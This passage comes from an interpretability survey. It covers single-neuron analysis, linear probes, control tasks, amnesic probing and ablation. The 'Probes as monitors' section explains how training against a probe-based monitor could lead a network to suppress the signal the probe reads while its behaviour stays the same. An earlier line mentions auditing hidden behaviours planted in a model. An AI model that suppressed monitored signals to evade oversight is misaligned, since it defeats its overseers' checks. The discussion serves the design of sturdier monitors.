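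The usual remedy became the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. *ESSI* (2026) describes the extra length and the penalty on non-zero values as the autoencoder's defining parts. Each number is meant to stand for one feature. Researchers found these features easier to interpret than neurons, although whether features learned from random networks look just as interpretable is a separate question. The drawback is that the researcher studies an approximation of the network.

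### The return of the neuron in 2026

Cammarata helped make the case for superposition, then withdrew much of it in an essay of October 2026. The best-known example came from the image network InceptionV1, where a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of units for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and interpreted it as the network storing "car" in a mixture of dog units for later layers to extract. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that mixture, and knows of no other published example of the same kind.

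The essay also reports a more direct test. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons when researchers first studied it. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes gave similar results. A smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated things in one neuron, so these results are evidence against superposition in these image classifiers. They are weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle far more than the contents of a photograph.

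For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count "poles". In many recent models an MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs x, after passing one of them through a curve (biases left out):

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that stays close to zero for strongly negative sums, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. A pole is one sign of one neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis, and warns that the percentages shift with the definition of a single job.

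*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more systematic measurements. The team, which includes Cammarata, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP block consists of many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neuron activations the model needs by switching off the weakest 92.2% in the chosen experts for each token. Next-token prediction loss rose by 2.9%, so the weak activations that make a neuron look confusing contribute little on average. This addresses a problem that La Rosa and colleagues raised for image networks, that a label based on a unit's strongest activations covers only a small part of what the unit does. If the rest barely matters, the label covers the important part.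 But a small average loss can hide a large loss on rare inputs, as it did when Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to beds and accuracy at recognizing youth hostels fell sharply.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the others in its effects. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and a judge model tested the description in several ways:

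- Given the description, the judge could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The judge also predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the predicted values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair.
- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

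The 73% comes from a stricter test, which requires the right strength at the right word and measures the effect on the model. The 95% looks less impressive because many neurons rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six of its flags will be false alarms.

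Two pieces of work from outside Goodfire support the same conclusion. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Many of the learned features largely duplicated a single MLP neuron, closely matching it in what activated them, what they output and when they were active. The strongest neuron activations were also about as interpretable as the transcoder's features.

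The other is a pair of posts by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

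One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron would seem polysemantic if judged only by the text that activates it, and an automatic description of what activates it did not mention "John".

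### Size, location and choice of text

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reports how Goodfire's sparsity result changes across 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of dense models, which are those without separate experts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons.

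| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers measure how long a complete account of a prediction would be, so they are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one function. An account with 286,000 parts is too long for a person to read, even if each part is easy to understand. The increase may also be somewhat exaggerated. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller allowance, and staying within it requires keeping more neurons.

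In Goodfire's study, Tigges and colleagues left a "shared expert" that processes every token untouched. Including that expert's neurons, inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that the original figure implies. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the requirement to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

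The group also questioned how selective the experts' neurons are. These neurons activate most strongly on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends to their expert. If an expert receives mostly one kind of token, its neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. The group had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

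A day earlier, Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, had argued that the two sides might be talking about different parts of the model. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. One reason is that the stream needs far more compression. In GPT-2 Small, 36,864 MLP neurons across 12 layers all write into a stream of 768 numbers. At most 768 of their output directions can be at right angles to one another, so the rest have to overlap. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Another reason is that a method that breaks a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than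 there are neurons.

If Linsefors is right, crowding in the stream is not evidence that neurons are polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) instead treats neurons as polysemantic and the crowded stream as an additional problem. Two components that never interact on real text can still appear strongly connected because their directions in the stream overlap. This problem would remain even if every neuron had a single function, because neurons also communicate through the stream.

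The choice of text also raises doubts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and wants tests on random words, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. BERT's unit 221 justifies the concern, because it had a clear but different meaning in each collection of sentences. Shone and Dunlap's approach avoids part of this problem because the vector a neuron writes does not depend on the text, although the text still affects when the neuron writes it and with what sign and strength.

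Sparse autoencoders, the alternative to studying neurons, assume that features are directions. John Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a language model's activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third. These vectors came from a search for such effects, and the directions a model uses in practice may be better behaved, but Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" directions in a way that excludes them. The result also bears on neurons, because a neuron writes one direction at varying strength. If meaning can depend on strength, knowing the direction is not enough to interpret the neuron.

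### What counts as one thing

Several of the 2026 figures depend on decisions about what to count, and the most consequential is the decision to count each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. If every neuron in a model did one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative, every pole would have one job, but every neuron would still be polysemantic in the older sense. Cammarata's 90% therefore can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, which came from counting whole neurons in a different model with weaker tools. Separating the signs makes sense because a neuron with a negative activation adds the opposite vector to the stream, but a study of whole neurons would probably report a lower figure.

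The cut-off for weak activations matters too. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so their conclusions are strongest for about 6% of a neuron's activations.

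The hardest decision is whether two things that activate a neuron are related. Cammarata followed one neuron through training as it detected first the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might call it polysemantic. Some activations of the *Titanic* neuron also seemed unrelated but turned out to come just before the word "boat". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) shows that ambiguous words can cause a similar confusion, since a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may be responding to two concepts or to one word. The study found that in 12-layer models such as GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons in any layer were selective for one sense of a word, so measures of polysemanticity can mistake a shared word for a mixture of concepts.

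This flexibility can also lead researchers to overrate neurons. A determined researcher can find some connection between almost any two inputs, and annotators saw patterns in 82% of BERT's random directions. A unifying explanation is credible if it predicts new activations and if random mixtures of neurons do not yield equally good explanations. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes for this purpose. The 95% accuracy and 73% recovery figures cover only neurons, so they are better evidence that neurons are interpretable than that neurons are the right units. Inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

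The usefulness of neurons is easier to measure, because no one has to decide how many concepts a neuron has. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, and used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through further training.

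## Reading information out of a layer with trained classifiers

To test whether a layer carries a given piece of information, researchers train a probe on the layer's whole activation vector. The probe can use one unit or all of them, so researchers don't have to choose units in advance. They can agree on the result even if they disagree about whether to study single neurons. A successful probe supports the second of the five claims, that the property is decodable.

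### How a linear probe works

The most common kind is the linear probe. For a yes-or-no property it computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w has one weight for each unit, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability the probe assigns to "yes" is p. Since p exceeds one half whenever w · h + b is positive, the boundary between the two answers is flat, and the probe succeeds if such a boundary separates the two kinds of input. For a property with more than two values, the probe has a w and a b for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

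In the road camera, a probe on units A and B with weights 6 and −6 and constant −3 gets a sum of 3 for a dog and −3 for a car or an empty road. It gives a probability of 0.95 that the first picture shows a dog and 0.05 for the other two. In practice the weights come from training:

1. Collect inputs and label each one for the property. Run them through the network, whose own weights stay fixed, and record the activation vector at one layer.
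2. Divide the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Adjust w and b to reduce the average loss on the training set. With y = 1 for "yes" and y = 0 for "no", the loss on one example is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the probe is confident and wrong.
4. Use the validation set to choose settings, such as how heavily to penalise large weights.
5. Measure accuracy on the test set, and compare it with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

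The held-out test is essential because a linear probe on 768 units can fit any labels on 769 examples, unless the activation vectors happen to line up in a special way. A perfect score on the training set may therefore mean nothing. The comparison in step 5 matters just as much. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on BERT to tell which words belong to names and what kind of thing each name refers to. The probe was right 93.5% of the time, but always giving the most common label would have been right 86.1% of the time.

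### From brain scans to network layers

Neuroscientists were decoding patterns of brain activity well before anyone probed a deep network this way. In the best-known early study, *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and scrambled images. They analysed voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe, a region involved in recognising objects. They split each person's data into two halves and tested, for example, whether the pattern for chairs in one half correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the other half than with the pattern for shoes. The same-category correlation was higher in 96% of such comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

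Haxby and colleagues then left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Even within the small area that responded most to faces, they could identify the category from the pattern 83% of the time. An fMRI contrast, which picks out the strongest responses, would have missed this information. They concluded that the representations of faces and objects are spread out and overlap, and that the face area is not dedicated to faces alone.

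The 2001 study used correlations rather than a trained classifier. *MVPA-Light*, a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, later applied a linear classifier to the same data. The classifier tended to mistake faces for cats, and one lifeless object for another.

The conclusion about how the brain organises its representations is less secure than the decoding result. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained an artificial network on six of the categories and applied pattern analysis to the layer that encoded objects. Their results agreed with those of Haxby and colleagues, but also with those of a later fMRI study that seemed to contradict Haxby's. If one network can produce both sets of results, neither set is strong evidence for a particular organisation.

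In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a 50-layer image classifier and trained each probe to name the object in the picture. Probe error fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last. Later probes also had more inputs, which may explain part of the drop. To save memory, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number, and later blocks have more channels, so the first probe received 256 numbers and the last received 2,048. But error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

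This improvement can seem puzzling, because a later layer can't contain more information about the picture than the layer it is computed from. If Y depends on the picture X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then the information that each shares with X obeys

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Later layers change the format of information that is already in the input. The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a lion, but no weighted sum of pixels can be used to detect the lion, whereas a weighted sum of activations can be after enough layers.

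### Two choices in designing a probe

The same inequality creates a difficulty with using more powerful probes. If a property can be decoded from a late layer, a strong enough probe can also decode it from every earlier layer and from the input. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina", because the signals leaving the eye determine what object a person is looking at, but the retina does not recognise objects. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) therefore bases the choice of a probe's expressivity, the range of functions it can learn, on what the researcher wants to know.

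The other choice is whether to predict the property from the activations or the activations from the property. Most probes of artificial networks are decoders, which do the first. Encoders do the second, as in the regressions neuroscientists use to predict brain data. The two can give very different results for the same layer. Suppose one unit's activation is s + g and another's is s, where s is the length of a sentence in words, with a standard deviation of 5, and g is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. A decoder can subtract one activation from the other and recover g perfectly. An encoder given only g can explain about 1% of the variance of the first unit (0.25 out of 25.25, if half the subjects are plural) and none of the second. Both results are correct, because the layer contains the subject's grammatical number but most of the variance in its activations comes from sentence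 length.

Ivanova and colleagues match the two choices to five research goals:

| Goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a property is predictable at all | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Find out which of two sets of features better describes the activations | Encoder | Can be unlimited, if the two sets are comparable |
| Choose what to change in an intervention | Either | No particular limit |
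| Find out whether later layers could easily use a property | Decoder | Limited to what a later layer could do |
| Discover how a layer arranges its information | Either | Simple, because the form of the probe is the hypothesis |

The condition in the second row is needed because richer feature sets have an unfair advantage. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict activations better than a list of its grammatical labels, without revealing much about how the network represents the sentence.

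### When the probe does the work

A small example shows why expressivity matters. Take the earlier problem of the animal that should press a lever when exactly one of two conditions holds, which is known as XOR. Here the conditions are two units of a layer, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the probe has to tell whether exactly one of them is active. A linear probe that got all four cases right would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant k for which

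w₁ + k > 0 and w₂ + k > 0 (one unit active: "yes")

k < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + k < 0 (none or both active: "no")

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k > 0. Adding the two in the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k < 0. These can't both be true, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. A nonlinear probe needs only one hidden unit, c = ReLU(a + b − 1), to get all four.

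| a | b | Correct answer | Linear probe: is a + b > ½? | c | Nonlinear probe: is a + b − 2c > ½? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes (wrong) | 1 | No |

The layer supplied a and b, but the nonlinear probe computed whether both were active, which is the hard part of the problem. If the layer already had a unit for the combination, as the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did, a linear probe would get all four cases right, and the network would have done that computation itself. The nonlinear probe scores 100% on either layer, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the layer has such a unit.

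With real data, nobody knows in advance how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself has learned rather than from information in the layer. A held-out test catches a probe that has memorised individual examples, but not one that has memorised words, because the same words occur in the training and test sets. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure the probe's contribution. It tested probes that used the language model ELMo's representations to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Because these labels were random, ELMo should not have encoded them, and a probe should succeed only by identifying each word and remembering its label.

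| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call this difference the probe's "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. However, the large nonlinear probe could have nearly matched its score by memorisation alone, and the linear probe also memorises a good deal.

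The control task can change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes label parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between part-of-speech accuracy and control-task accuracy is larger in the second layer, at 31.4 points. The first layer's small lead may come from being closer to the input, where a probe can more easily identify the word, rather than from representing parts of speech better.

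The large probe also often mislabelled "Systems" in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself. If so, this is another case of the XOR problem, and the error comes from the probe rather than ELMo.

Critics have objected to the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with prompts to the language model. This method scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the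 least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's tests had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that success on random labels may not come entirely from the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising an arbitrary label for every word takes more bits than learning a simple rule. Description length also reflects how easily the information can be extracted, which researchers usually want to know and accuracy alone doesn't show.

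### From "decodable" to "represented"

Suppose a probe is simple, passes its controls and works on new data. Many neuroscientists would then infer that the activity represents the property. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and reconstruct the argument for it:

1. Successful decoding shows that patterns of activity contain information about the stimulus.
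2. If patterns of activity represent something, it must be possible to decode it from them.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers resemble the brain's own way of reading its signals, so whatever they can read, the brain can use.
5. Successful decoding with a linear classifier is therefore strong evidence of what the activity represents.

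The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is plausible, but it supports inferring decodability from representation, and the dictum needs the reverse inference. Ritchie and colleagues accept something like the third for the sake of argument, so the dictum depends on the fourth, which they reject. A linear classifier is "informationally greedy", meaning that it will use any information that distinguishes the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

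Their best example is motion perception. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, do. Yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Someone relying on decoding accuracy would wrongly conclude that V1, rather than V5/MT+, is the area that represents motion. Other researchers have traced the difference to a bias in how V1's voxels respond to direction, which has little to do with how the cells encode it.

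Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. Single-cell recordings in macaques show that certain areas strongly represent face identity, but researchers could not decode identity from fMRI patterns in those areas.

The argument is stronger for artificial networks. Activations are exact, so there are no voxels to introduce a bias. An MLP block also begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a linear probe is a fair model of at least the first step a later layer could use to read the information. But this supports only the claim that the network *could* use a property. Whether it does depends on its weights, and in the road camera the weight from unit C is zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers who report decodability as computation are claiming something different from what they measured, and reports that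 a probe scores above chance even on a BERT with random weights.

Neuroscientists can strengthen the inference that the brain uses decoded information by linking the decoded pattern to behaviour. In one experiment, researchers could decode the category of a shape from two visual areas, but decoding from only one of them worked on trials the subject got right and failed on trials the subject got wrong. Ritchie and colleagues still consider this kind of link too weak, because an area may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They prefer studies where the layout of the activity predicts details of behaviour. In two such studies, people categorised a picture faster when the activity pattern it evoked lay further from the classifier's boundary. Researchers who study artificial networks can test use more directly by changing what information the network needs or has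 and observing the effect.

### Properties a network encodes but does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) varied whether tense could help a network with its task. Their networks read two sentences and classified the first as implying the second, contradicting it or neither. One group of networks trained on 69,652 pairs where every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the classification. A second group trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. A probe then classified new sentences as past or present. To keep the probe from memorizing that "walked" is past, the team put each word that reveals the tense in only one of the probe's training, validation and test sets.

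For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. So we can learn almost nothing from the accuracy of these probes about whether the task required the property.

Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When a network of the same type started from random word vectors and trained on the full range of sentences, the probe's accuracy was 61.4% instead of 82.5%. But even with random word vectors, networks whose task didn't require tense encoded it about as well as the others. "Walks" and "walked" have different vectors, and a network will probably preserve some of that difference unless its training favors removing it.

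Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task to rule out the possibility that the probed information was secretly useful to the network. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The team inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. It did worse on smaller networks, presumably because they had less room for information irrelevant to the task.

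### Removing a property to see whether the network uses it

Elazar and colleagues changed what the network has. In amnesic probing, the researcher trains a linear probe for a property, removes the direction it found from every activation vector, trains a new probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer. To remove one direction w from a vector h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

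h′ = h − [(w · h)/(w · w)] w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the subtracted part is (2, 2) and h′ is (1, −1). The subtraction makes w · h′ = 0 for every input, so a probe with weights w always computes the same sum. The researcher passes the cleaned vectors to the rest of the network and measures how much worse the network does at its task.

Any large enough change to the activations will harm a network's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They did this at BERT's final layer and measured how often the model predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and its accuracy before any directions were removed was about 94%.

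| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
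| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find where phrases begin and end with 83–85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. Yet removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and only retain a trace of them in the last. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, removing the information did lower accuracy by about one percentage point. Across the six properties, how well a probe could decode a property had almost no correlation with how much its removal hurt BERT's predictions, although six is a small number from which to conclude that no correlation exists.

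The large effects in the first two rows are less trustworthy. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and removing 738 directions destroys almost all the information in them, as the random control shows. *LEACE* (2023) found that 20 rounds of the same procedure removed 360 dimensions and still left some information about parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property, so by the method's standard there was no evidence that BERT used either property.

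They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes only one direction per category, the difference between the category's average vector and the average of all the others. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the vectors less. With 45 part-of-speech categories, word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4% with mean projection and to 71.0% with LEACE, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94%. So BERT does depend on parts of speech, but removing them lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original experiment. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 12 broader categories instead, BERT became much worse at predicting words such as "the" and "a" but lost no accuracy on verbs.

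Amnesic probing improves on decoding because it tests whether the network depends on the information. But all three methods remove only what a linear probe can find. In the XOR layer with two units, they would find nothing to remove, and a later layer could still compute the answer from a and b. A network whose performance doesn't drop may therefore still be using the property in a form the method did not remove.

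### Probes as monitors

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the network uses what a probe reads. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of brain–machine interfaces, which decode activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Engineers judge the decoder by how well the limb moves and draw no conclusions about what the neurons represent.

A probe can serve as a monitor in the same way. A company that wants to know when people use its language model for fraud can train a probe on activations from labelled conversations and run it during later ones. The model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication per coordinate, far less computation than having a second model read every conversation. Labelling is worth the effort because classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detect harmful text better than the neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected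 without labels.

A probe can serve as a monitor if its score reliably correlates with the behaviour of interest, even if the network does not use the information the probe reads. The road camera's unused unit C, for example, would make a perfect dog detector, and a probe that detects fraud from activations the model does not use can still protect the company's customers. The finding that networks encode properties their task does not require is therefore an advantage for monitoring, because it means more information is available to a probe.

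Because fraud is rare, a monitor can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. The same problem arises with descriptions of neurons that rarely fire. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve fraud. A monitor that catches 90 of them and flags 1% of the innocent conversations raises about 10,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold on p might cut false alarms to 0.01% of innocent conversations, or about 100, but reduce the number of frauds caught to 70. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what happens after an alarm. The company can tolerate many false alarms if each one only triggers a check by a slower, more accurate system, but not if each one blocks a customer.

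The monitor also has to work on conversations unlike those it was trained on. If all the fraudulent examples came from one collection and the innocent ones from another, the probe may have learned to tell the collections apart, and a test set drawn from the same two collections would not reveal this. Ravichander and colleagues guarded against a simple version of this problem by keeping the telltale words separate. The equivalent for a monitor is to hold out entire kinds of fraud, languages or sources of text from training and report accuracy on those.

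What the network uses matters again when the network changes. If further training altered unit C, which the road camera doesn't use, the camera would work exactly as before, so ordinary tests of the camera would not show that the monitor reading C had failed. If the training penalised the network whenever the monitor raised an alarm, the easiest way to avoid the penalty could be to suppress C without changing the behaviour. A monitor that read A and B would be harder to evade, because the camera can't recognise dogs without them.

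## Damaging a network to learn what its parts do

Ablation removes a part of the network, such as a unit or a layer, to test the third of the five claims, that the part is necessary for a task. It differs from amnesic probing, which removes a property from a whole layer but leaves the units in place. Neurologists have reasoned this way since the 1860s, when Paul Broca linked the loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. When researchers remove a unit from an artificial network, they have to replace its output with some number, because the next layer's formula still requires one, and their choice can change the result.

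### Three ways to switch off a unit

Suppose a language model has to choose between "is" and "are". One unit has activation 5 when the subject is plural and 3 when it is singular, and half of the sentences have plural subjects. If u is the unit's activation, the model gives "are" the probability

p = sigmoid(u − 4)

and gives "is" the rest. There are three common ways to ablate the unit:

- Zero ablation sets u to 0.
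- Mean ablation sets u to its average over many inputs, which is 4.
- Resample ablation sets u to its value on another input chosen at random, so it is 5 half the time and 3 the other half, whatever the subject.

The loss is the same one that trains a probe, −log of the probability given to the right answer.

| Ablation | Value of u | Probability of "are" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 for plural, 3 for singular | 0.73 or 0.27 | 0.31 |
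| Zero | 0 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| Mean | 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Resample | 5 or 3 at random | 0.73 or 0.27 at random | 0.81 |

Without any information about the subject, the lowest possible loss is 0.69, which is what mean ablation gives. Losing that information therefore raises the loss by 0.38. Zero ablation raises it by 1.70, about four and a half times as much. The extra increase comes from setting the unit to 0, a value it never has on a real sentence and one that makes the model extremely confident in "is".

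Resampling uses only values that the unit takes in normal operation. It reduces the network's performance more than mean ablation does, because half of the replacements are wrong and give the later layers wrong information rather than none. Neither method entirely avoids unfamiliar states, because the average of 4 is also a value the unit never has, and resampling can combine a "plural" value in one unit with "singular" values in its neighbours.

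Zeroing a unit can make it look important when it only supplies a constant. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on every input, and training has adjusted the later weights and biases to suit. Setting it to 0 shifts every sum it feeds into, so the model may fail at arithmetic, spelling and translation, and the unit looks vital to all three. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, which is also 10, so nothing changes. The unit carries no information about the input, and a bias could replace it.

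Whether the damaged weights are set to zero or to their average does not always matter in practice. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set random shares of the weights to zero in five models of about a billion parameters, damaging one weight matrix at a time. They got similar results when they used the average instead. They still treat such a lesion as a "controlled stress test" rather than a direct view of what the part normally does, because it can put the model in states it never encountered in training.

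### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two activations, max(a, b), and both are 1 whenever a dog is present. Removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output. Someone who removes one unit at a time will conclude that neither is necessary and miss that the network needs at least one of them. If the output is instead the smaller activation, min(a, b), removing either unit destroys it.

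| Units left working | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

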